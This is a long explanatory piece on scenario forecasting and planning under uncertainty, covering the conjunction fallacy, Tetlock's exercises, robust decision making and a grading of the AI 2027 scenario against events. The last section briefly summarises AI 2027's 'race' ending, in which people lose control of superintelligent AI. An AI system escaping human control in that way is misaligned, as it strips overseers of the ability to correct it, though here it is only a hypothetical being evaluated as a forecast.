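The Istanbul forecasters also have a defence that doesn't depend on wording. The scenario about Poland may have reminded them of a cause they had overlooked. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't thought of Poland puts the chance of a suspension of relations at 0.1%. After reading the scenario, the forecaster gives an invasion followed by a suspension a 0.4% chance. The forecaster should then raise the estimate for a suspension from any cause to about 0.5%. The new estimates obey the conjunction rule, even though 0.4% is higher than the original 0.1%.

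This could explain the difference between the two groups without any faulty reasoning about probability. The mistake would instead be one group's failure to think of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman described the earthquake as a "reminder" of how a flood could happen. One objection is that professional forecasters would already have known about the crisis in Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981. But they may not have thought of it while filling in a questionnaire.

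A better test would be to ask the same forecasters for the chance of a suspension before and after they read the scenario. If they raised their estimate for the suspension above their estimate for the whole scenario, they would have learned of a cause without breaking the conjunction rule. Anyone reading a forecast can make the same check. The estimate for the ending should cover every route to it, including the one in the story.

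### Tetlock's scenario exercises

If details mainly alerted people to real causes, working through scenarios should make forecasts more accurate. Philip Tetlock tested this by having experts consider possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for the Japanese economy. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how the experts in the Canadian exercise first gave probabilities for a simple question about whether the country would break up. These added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into detailed branches, with different combinations of election and referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The probabilities the experts gave these branches added up to 158% on average.

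Tetlock's most open-minded experts, whom he called "foxes", did worst in this exercise. They drew on many ideas and readily considered opposing views, whereas "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but here their probabilities added up to an average of 209%. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to this error, while hedgehogs dismissed the stranger possibilities. Tetlock thought that vivid, plausible plots made it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

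Scaling the probabilities down so that they add up to 100% doesn't remove the advantage of an outcome that was split into more scenarios. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up. After considering five ways it could happen, the expert gives each a 20% chance, for a total of 100%, but also gives Canada a 58% chance of staying together. Dividing everything by 1.58 corrects the sum but leaves a 63% chance of a break-up, compared with 25% at the start.

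Tetlock's foxes had this problem. After scaling, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Econlib reports that the exercises had raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen. This counts against the idea that details mainly reveal overlooked causes, but the evidence covers only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected secession by little more than one percentage point in 1995, so a high estimate for a break-up wasn't absurd, but probabilities that add up to 209% are mistaken whatever the outcome.

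Training may help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6–11% in a series of forecasting tournaments. The training covered errors of judgement in general, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling scenarios better.

### Morgan and Keith's case against storylines

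In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this psychology to energy and emissions scenarios. Analysts often write a few detailed storylines, usually without assigning probabilities, to make people consider a wider range of futures. Morgan and Keith argued that this tends to have the opposite effect. As a storyline becomes more detailed, most people find it more probable and have more trouble imagining other ways to reach the same outcome, so they become overconfident and underestimate the range of possible futures.

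A scenario might have electricity demand doubling because drivers switch to electric cars. Readers who absorb the details about batteries and charging stations may overestimate the chance of this scenario. They may also forget that heat pumps, new factories or a run of hot summers could double demand without any electric cars. The first mistake can raise their estimate of the chance that demand doubles and the second can lower it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

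Morgan and Keith's argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The record of energy projections is consistent with it. EIA's side cases missed most outcomes, and the models used for climate planning all underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. But limits built into the models could explain these failures without any effect of storytelling. The emissions scenarios of 2000 had four elaborate storylines, yet their range included actual emissions. The experiments also tested reactions to a sentence or two, not the judgement of modellers who spend months on a storyline.

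They proposed tailoring projections to particular decision-makers instead. An analyst advising a utility on whether to build a power station could start with the quantity that matters, such as peak demand in 2040, and divide its possible values into ranges. The analyst would look for several routes to each range, particularly the highest and lowest, and then give each range a probability. Stories would still help to find the routes, but no single story would stand for a whole range. Tetlock's exercise showed that listing routes can itself inflate probabilities, so the analyst would have to avoid overestimating the probability of the ranges with the most routes.

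### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a scenario describes a railway line that opens in 2035 after ten steps, such as the government approving the money, a court rejecting an appeal and engineers finishing a tunnel. If each step has a 90% chance of happening and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the scenario will probably not come true even though each step is likely.

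Real steps usually depend on each other, in which case the answer depends on what the 90% means. It may be the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The exact formula is then

P(all ten) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given 1) × P(step 3 given 1 and 2) × …

and the result is still 35%, however strongly the steps are linked. If the 90% is instead each step's overall chance, without knowing what happened earlier, then the links matter a great deal.

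Suppose the economy has an 80% chance of being strong, and each of ten steps has a 99% chance of happening in a strong economy and a 54% chance in a weak one. The overall chance of each step is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54, or 90%. If nothing else links the steps, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.54^10, or 72%.

| How the steps are linked | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
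| Exactly one step always fails | 0% |
| Independent | 35% |
| All depend on the economy | 72% |
| All succeed or fail together | 90% |

The first row could describe a case where there is only enough money for nine of the steps. Each step could still be 90% likely, but the whole scenario would be impossible. So if a forecaster knows only that each step is 90% likely, the scenario's probability could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

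The steps in a coherent scenario usually make each other more likely, which is an advantage over a list of unrelated predictions. Treating the steps as independent therefore tends to make the whole scenario look too unlikely. But however coherent it is, a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely step.

### One story for a family of futures

Few authors expect every detail of their scenario to come true. They may offer it as one example of a family of similar futures, as a reader might take AI 2027 to represent many futures in which AI speeds up AI research. The family is more probable than any one story in it. Suppose only four of the ten railway steps are essential and the rest are details such as which contractor digs the tunnel. If the steps are independent, the four essential ones have a 66% chance (0.9^4) of all happening, compared with 35% for all ten.

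This defence is sound if the author says in advance which details are essential. Otherwise a defender could count a line that opens in 2045 on a different route as "something like" the scenario. The conjunction rule still applies to the features that define the family. Kahn and Wiener's eight variations shared the assumption of stable borders, so the Soviet breakup contradicted them all.

A broader set of scenarios is more likely to include what happens, but it is less informative. Tversky and Kahneman give the example that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. They didn't think a preference for informative answers fully explained the conjunction fallacy, since people also made the error in numerical estimates and bets. Still, detailed scenarios are worth writing because they are more informative,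 as long as readers don't take that to mean they are more likely.

### A story that nobody calls likely

Like Kahn and Wiener, an author can also avoid claiming that the whole scenario is likely. The railway scenario could be more likely than any other single course of events and still not happen about two times in three. It would remain useful for working out what the project needs and where it might get stuck.

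But a disclaimer may not change how readers react. Tversky and Kahneman never told the forecasters in Istanbul that an invasion of Poland was likely, yet those who read about one gave higher estimates. The defence also fails once the author uses the story as a reason to expect its ending. An author who tells investors that the line will open by 2035 needs to estimate how likely that is, and a plausible account of one way it could happen isn't such an estimate.

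### When multiplication makes an outcome look too unlikely

Critics can also misuse the arithmetic by dividing the path to an outcome into many stages, giving each a probability that sounds cautious, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

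A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky's criticisms of the method don't depend on that result. People tend to forget that success at one stage is evidence about the next. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than most people thought at the start. If the chances at successive stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been about 14%.

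People are also reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. If each of the ten railway steps really has a 97% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the whole scenario has a 74% chance. A critic who lowers each figure to 90%, which may seem like a modest correction, reduces the scenario's probability to 35%.

The calculation can also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. If the line has a 35% chance of opening on time through the ten steps, and a 40% chance of opening on time in some other way if any step fails, its total chance is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4, or 61%. The probability of the ten-step scenario is therefore much lower than the probability that the line opens on time.

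The conjunction rule still holds, and multiplication gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. Accusing a critic of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that any particular estimate was too low. An enthusiast can always say that a sceptic was too cautious at every step, and the sceptic can always lower the total by thinking of another step.

Splitting a question into parts can therefore push an estimate either way. Tetlock's experts overestimated the probability of an outcome when they divided it into alternative branches, and Silver got a very low figure when he divided one into stages that all had to go well. A separate estimate that doesn't use the parts is a useful check. If only 20% of comparable railway lines opened by their planned date, a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gets 74% should be able to explain why this line is so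 much more likely to open on time.

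## Do people decide better with one baseline, several scenarios or a robust plan?

A wrong forecast can still lead to a good decision. Suppose a town needs a water-treatment plant, and the manufacturer sells only two sizes, for 20 or 40 million litres a day. Planners forecast demand of 28 million litres a day, so they buy the larger plant. If demand turns out to be 38 million, their forecast was 26% too low, but they would have bought the same plant with a perfect forecast.

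An unbiased forecast can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose demand is as likely to end up above the town's forecast as below it. If the planners build just enough capacity to meet the forecast, they have a 50% chance of running short, which is too high if a shortage costs much more than spare capacity.

### One decision, four rules

Now suppose the manufacturer can build the plant with a capacity of any multiple of 5 million litres a day, but nobody can enlarge it later. In the baseline for 2045, the town has 100,000 residents and uses 200 litres a day per resident, including water for local industry, which comes to 20 million litres a day. The population could reach 150,000, or use could reach 300 litres per resident. Either change alone would raise demand to 30 million litres a day, and both together would raise it to 45 million because the increases multiply.

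Each million litres of daily capacity that nobody needs costs the town $1 million. Each million litres it lacks costs $3 million, because it has to buy water from its neighbours. The table gives the resulting losses in millions of dollars. For the last two columns, each change has a 40% chance.

| Plant size | Demand 20 | Demand 30 | Demand 45 | Expected loss, changes independent | Expected loss, changes always together |
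|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 75 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 45 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

**Plan for the baseline.** The planners build for 20 million litres. If the changes are independent, the baseline is the most likely combination, with a 36% chance. But the plant is too small in the other 64% of cases, and this plan has the highest expected loss of the four.

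**The planners vary one assumption at a time**, much as EIA does in its side cases. They raise the population, then return it to its original value and raise water use. Demand is 30 million litres both times, so they build for 30 million and believe they have covered every case. If population and water use both rise, they lose $45 million.

A town that wants to **minimise expected loss** should add capacity whenever the chance of needing it is above 25%, because an extra million litres costs $1 million if nobody needs it and saves $3 million if somebody does. Each of the two changes has a 40% chance. If they are independent, demand has a 64% chance of exceeding 20 million litres and a 16% chance of exceeding 30 million, so the town should build for 30 million. But a large food factory might bring both new residents and heavy water use. If the changes always happen together, demand has a 40%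 chance of reaching 45 million, and the town should build for that. The best plant is then 50% larger only because of how the changes are linked, which planners can't discover by varying one assumption at a time.

**The planners can choose the plant with the smallest worst regret.** Regret is how much more a choice loses than the best choice would have lost, given what happened. Here the best choice always has a loss of zero, so the losses in the table are also the regrets. From the smallest plant to the largest, the worst regrets are $75 million, $45 million, $20 million and $25 million, so the planners build for 40, where the worst regret is $20 million.

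The regret rule needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which futures the planners list. If they leave out the case where both changes happen, they build for 30 million litres instead of 40 million. If they add a future with demand of 80 million litres, they build for 65 million, however unlikely that future is. So they still have to judge which futures are likely enough to include.

### Robust decision making

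In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which sets out a method for decisions where people can't agree on probabilities. It is called robust decision making. A robust decision does acceptably well across many futures, even if another choice would be better in any one of them. Analysts who use the method typically take these steps:

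1. List the possible plans and the goals they should meet.
2. Build a model that calculates how well a plan meets the goals.
3. Choose a range for each uncertain assumption.
4. Run every plan through a large number of combinations of those assumptions.
5. Find out what the futures in which a promising plan fails have in common.
6. Change the plan to deal with those futures, and test it again.
7. Show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs.

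In one application, *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* compares limits on the share of fish that boats may catch with fixed limits on the total catch. It varies greenhouse-gas emissions and the numbers in the equations for how fast the fish reproduce. It also varies the equations themselves, which allows for some structural error.

For the town, the analysts might try nine populations from 80,000 to 160,000 and nine levels of water use from 160 to 320 litres, which makes 81 futures. A plant for 30 million litres is too small in 32 of them. The analysts then look for a simple description of these failures, a step that Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) call "scenario discovery" in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. Of the 32 failures, 27 have at least 120,000 residents and water use of at least 220 litres, and the plant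 is large enough in only three of the futures that fit this description. The analysts found this scenario by asking where the plan fails, whereas people who write a baseline usually start from what they expect.

The planners can then look for a better plan. Suppose they build for 30 million litres and spend $4 million on land and pipes so that they can add 15 million later. If demand reaches 45 million, shortages before the extension opens cost them another $6 million. The total loss is $14 million at the lowest demand, $4 million at the middle level and $10 million at the highest. The expected loss is $8.6 million if the changes are independent and $12.4 million if they always happen together.

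This flexible plan has a lower worst loss than any plant in the table and a lower expected loss in both columns, so people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on it. Such agreement isn't always possible. If the land and pipes cost more than about $6.2 million, the ordinary plant for 30 million litres would have a lower expected loss for people who think the changes are independent.

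The method takes a model, skilled analysts and a lot of computing. As with climate models, there are usually too many combinations to run, so analysts run a sample. If they don't think to vary a mistaken structural assumption, like the lack of a food limit in the rabbit forecasts, all the runs share the error.

"Robust" also has more than one definition. If it means having the smallest worst regret, the best of the four plants in the table is the one for 40 million litres. If it means keeping the town's loss to $10 million or less in as many of the four combinations as possible, the best is the plant for 30 million, which does so in three. This second rule counts the combinations equally, which amounts to giving each a 25% chance. Supporters of expected loss can fairly object that it would be better to state the probabilities and argue about them.

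Some critics worry about what happens when people ignore probability. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution report on scenarios about AI and security, gives the example of the "one percent doctrine" on Iraq. American officials who followed it treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. Robust decision making doesn't require people to ignore probability, since they can use probabilities at the last step, but the regret rule can lead to a similar mistake if the list of futures includes an extreme one.

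### Choices made with scenarios and with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, tested whether scenarios help people find robust plans. They asked participants to recommend a policy for a fishery that had to balance economic and environmental goals. They randomly assigned participants to explore the options on one of two computer displays, which presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Only the forecast display gave probabilities.

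*Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), a report of a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, says that 18 of the 79 possible policies had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust. Both groups explored the policies in similar ways and were equally good at finding ones with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

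This is the most direct evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. The scenario group seems to have gained robustness without giving up much expected value. Lempert had helped invent robust decision making, so he had a stake in the result. The forecast group also had more than a single baseline, so the experiment compared scenarios against probabilities. According to Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, earlier work had suggested that scenarios help people design additional, more adaptable options. In the experiment, scenarios had more effect on which policy people chose than on how they searched.

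Experts, too, moved towards flexible plans after a day spent on scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops for American transport agencies. At one of them, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, before and after working with several scenarios. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

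The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice for their actual plans. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The researchers also didn't measure whether the benefits of flexibility outweighed its drawbacks in these cases.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy, which is a drawback because those players have the strongest reason to keep using it.

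### When optimistic and pessimistic scenarios did harm

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) found the opposite in a short-term task. Sixty-eight business students saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. They forecast the next week's demand, stated their confidence, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products. Some also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong language.

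The researchers had generated the demand at random around a constant average of 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product.

| Group | Students | Average forecast error | Chance of meeting a product's demand in full | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

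Students without scenarios made better forecasts and production decisions than students with them. Forecasting software was more accurate still, with an average error of 10.7 units. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and kept the rest of their reasoning, the difference between the groups' decisions was no longer significant. The scenarios had therefore worsened the decisions mainly by making the forecasts less accurate.

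The students had read too much into the latest week. In the less erratic series, when the last figure was 10 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units, and those with scenarios by about 15. Goodwin and his colleagues think that students who saw demand rise in the last week believed the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and that those who saw it fall did the reverse. The students still rated the scenarios as useful, at over 4 out of 5.

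The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because demand was random and the stories contained no real information about it. A scenario about a supplier's dispute could improve a forecast if the dispute were real. But someone who plans around AI trends could make the same mistake, by believing the fast scenario after many new results and the slow one after a few months with little news.

### Do several scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

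Experiments mostly don't support the claim, often made by scenario planners, that considering several futures cures overconfidence. Goodwin's students underestimated how much demand varied in all but 6 of 408 cases, and the scenarios made no significant difference. In a 1987 experiment that Goodwin and his co-authors describe, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past sales figures. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

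In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. According to Phadnis and his team, the participants were psychology students and the quantities included the world population and Chicago's murder rate. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios affected a separate measure of how uncertain people felt about the quantity itself. People can therefore feel more confident in a forecast without giving a narrower range.

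The psychologist Paul Schoemaker reported a more hopeful result in 1993. After working with scenarios, his business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. He suggested that the conjunction fallacy had led them to give more weight to extreme outcomes, which would partly correct their overconfidence.

Schoemaker had no control group, and later researchers have been unable to confirm his explanation. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment that failed to reproduce his findings. Phadnis and his team didn't find the effect either, though they used a different scenario method. Their experts' average confidence was 81% both before and after a workshop with several scenarios, even though 70% of the individual judgements had changed.

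Asking people for the likelihood of every possible outcome does not reliably reduce overconfidence either. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Asking for every likelihood usually increased overconfidence, contrary to the researchers' expectations, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. Giving people the probabilities may work better. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people decided better with numerical measures of risk than with a best guess alone, though not as well as they could have.

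The wording of a scenario exercise can also change how wide a range of outcomes people give. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people diagrams of what might push British house prices or COVID-19 deaths up or down. They then asked for a high and a low value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". In a simple version of the house-price task, the gap between the two values averaged about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising".

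People understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. This is a problem for authors who call a scenario plausible to avoid saying how probable it is. People gave wider ranges in response to "surprising", which helps if their ranges would otherwise be too narrow. But the researchers didn't test whether the wider ranges were better calibrated, or whether people who gave them would make better decisions.

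### Stock analysts with three valuations

The investment bank Morgan Stanley uses a method close to a baseline with variants. Since January 2007 it has required its analysts to publish a base-case value, an optimistic "bull" value and a pessimistic "bear" value for each company they cover. *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty*, by Peter Joos and co-authors, found that a wider gap between the cases predicted larger errors in the valuation and larger changes in the company's business. It also found that the analysts became better at judging risk after the financial crisis.

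These variants were therefore more informative than EIA's side cases, which missed most outcomes. This may be because stock analysts cover many companies and soon see how their valuations turn out. But the gap between variants can be wider for riskier companies and still be too narrow for all of them.

Joos also writes in *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the scenarios made forecasts more accurate and less optimistic. Neither result appears in the study's abstract, and Joos says in the same article that the base cases stayed too optimistic throughout. There is good evidence that readers can use variants to judge how far to trust a baseline, but weak evidence that writing variants improves the baseline.

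### The baseline as an anchor and as a common reference

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or story one considers. Montgomery and Nelson argue that people are more likely to anchor if they plan with a single scenario. They add that people who read several scenarios often anchor on one of them anyway, as Goodwin's students may have done.

Phadnis and his team found that working with a single scenario can shift experts' judgements to suit it. Before comparing all the scenarios, each expert at a workshop spent the morning on a single scenario assigned at random. Many then changed their minds about particular investments. At one workshop, 47% of all changed judgements became more favourable and 53% became less favourable. For investments that suited the expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, while for those that looked wasteful in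 it, 69% became less favourable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers decided which investments suited a scenario by counting the votes of the same experts whose opinions they were tracking, so the two measures were likely to agree. Experts who were completely certain beforehand changed only about 36% of their judgements, so a scenario has less influence on people who have already made up their minds.

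A set of scenarios can also anchor people if the scenarios share an assumption. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear-war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. She argued that planning for a surprise attack encourages governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

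The main argument for a single baseline is that it makes plans comparable. Suppose one engineer says that repairing the town's old plant would leave 3 million litres of water a day to spare, and another says that a new plant would leave 5 million. Both plans provide the same 25 million litres a day, but the first engineer assumed 110,000 residents and the second 100,000, each using 200 litres. If both had used the same baseline, they would have reported the same surplus. Climate researchers give many models the same emissions for this reason, and Hanson also argues for simple baselines as a fixed point for comparison.

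A baseline can help people compare two plans even if it is unlikely to come true, because an error in it affects both. The ranking can still change in a different future. For example, a plan that is cheaper at 20 million litres a day may be more expensive at 45 million. It is sensible to use one baseline to describe plans in the same terms, then test them across many futures before choosing a plan.

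Planners can also limit anchoring by writing down their own ideas before they read or discuss the baseline. Parker recommends a similar step in group exercises, because people come up with fewer ideas of their own while discussing one person's idea.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

Experiments on scenario planning are extremely rare, according to Derbyshire and his co-authors. When Phadnis and his team searched the literature for their 2014 article, they found only three that tested managerial judgement, and all three used students as participants. None of the experiments above compared a single baseline with the same baseline plus variants, so they can't show whether perturbing its parameters improves decisions. They also didn't test whether variants that change one assumption at a time leave people worse prepared for a decision like the town's, in which two assumptions might change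 together.

A direct test would give several groups of planners the same decision, with each group receiving information in a different format: a baseline alone, a baseline with variants, several contrasting scenarios, a probability distribution or a robust analysis. The researchers would calculate each group's losses across thousands of simulated futures, including some that none of the materials had mentioned. The fishery experiment came closest to this test, but it compared only two of these formats.

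The experiments also lasted a day or less, or used simulated outcomes, so they don't show whether an organisation that plans with scenarios for ten years does better than one that plans around a baseline. Phadnis and his team mention a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but stronger companies may be more likely to pay for it. None of the experiments involved decisions about AI, so people who design policy tests around AI scenarios have to rely on evidence from fisheries, freight and phone sales.

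## The AI 2027 scenario measured against events

In August 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario about AI that runs to 2026, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published AI 2027. Readers can now check almost all of the 2021 scenario and about twenty months of AI 2027 against events.

### The scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, tried to write the most realistic detailed history of the future he could. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual practice of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. He often settled for a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

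He wrote the story more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In it, people enjoy talking to chatbots in 2022. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers the cost within about a year. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally do useful work. AI propaganda and censorship also split the internet into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

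In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions were right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader thought specific technical claims did better than claims about society. One of the weakest predictions was that many new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024.

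These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. Some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in an earlier study, but his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average.

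Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions for the later years in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He judged that he had correctly predicted the arrival of AI agents and assistants. He thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda, though he found its effect hard to measure. The internet did not split as he had described.

Kokotajlo was also wrong about how developers would create agents, although he had the right year. In his story, they train language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Developers actually trained models on coding, mathematics and web research, and an AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story. Someone who used the story to decide which research to follow would have chosen the wrong field.

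The success of the 2021 scenario is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because people paid more attention to it after it started coming true, and nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from that year that failed. AI 2027 is a better test in this respect because it was famous before anyone could know how it would turn out.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* using much the same method as before. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in technical research. The blogger Scott Alexander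 rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and automate much of its coding in 2026. In 2027 they speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives around the end of the year. China steals OpenBrain's best model and stays close behind. In the original "race" ending, the competition continues and people lose control of AI. The team then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Both endings depend on AI taking over AI research in 2027, so both would be wrong if it didn't.

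Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy", so it's fair to grade the scenario as a forecast. Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims, as the conjunction rule implies. He told Collier that he sees such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Working out the details sometimes shows him that an outcome is more plausible than he had thought, and sometimes exposes plot holes he can't fix.

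### Why the most likely year came before the median

In November 2025 the team added a note to the AI 2027 website clarifying that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was somewhat later.

Alexander had already given this explanation when the scenario came out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Another member of the team gave the same figure in a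 comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*.

The most likely path can finish earlier than the median. Suppose, for example, that a project has three consecutive steps, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four.

| Total time | Probability | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 22.5% | 35.0% |
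| 5 years | 13.5% | 48.5% |
| 6 years | 17.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 years | 18.0% | 84.2% |
| 8 years or more | 15.8% | 100% |

Each of the three steps will most likely take one year, so a writer who always chooses the most likely next event has the project finishing in three years. That path is more likely than any other, but its probability is only 12.5%. The most likely total is four years, because any one of the three steps could be the one that takes two years. The median is six years. Delays outweigh time saved because a step can take three years longer than expected but can't take less than zero time.

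The AI 2027 team's actual forecasts spread probability over many years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance of this by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the scenario's first six months, argued that a chain of most likely steps would run too fast. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had not always picked the most likely event. They included specific research breakthroughs that were each unlikely, for example, because they expected some breakthroughs to happen. The scenario is therefore somewhere between a strict chain of most likely steps and a typical future.

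Anyone grading the AI 2027 scenario has to allow for any gap between its timeline and Kokotajlo's median forecast. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in about mid-2027, 27 months after publication. If Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, he expected this to take 39 months, so events moving at 69% (27/39) of the scenario's speed would match his median.

### The team's own grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated the "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%.

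The scenario's rapid takeoff to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it slightly later because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

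| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain's (OpenAI's) annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
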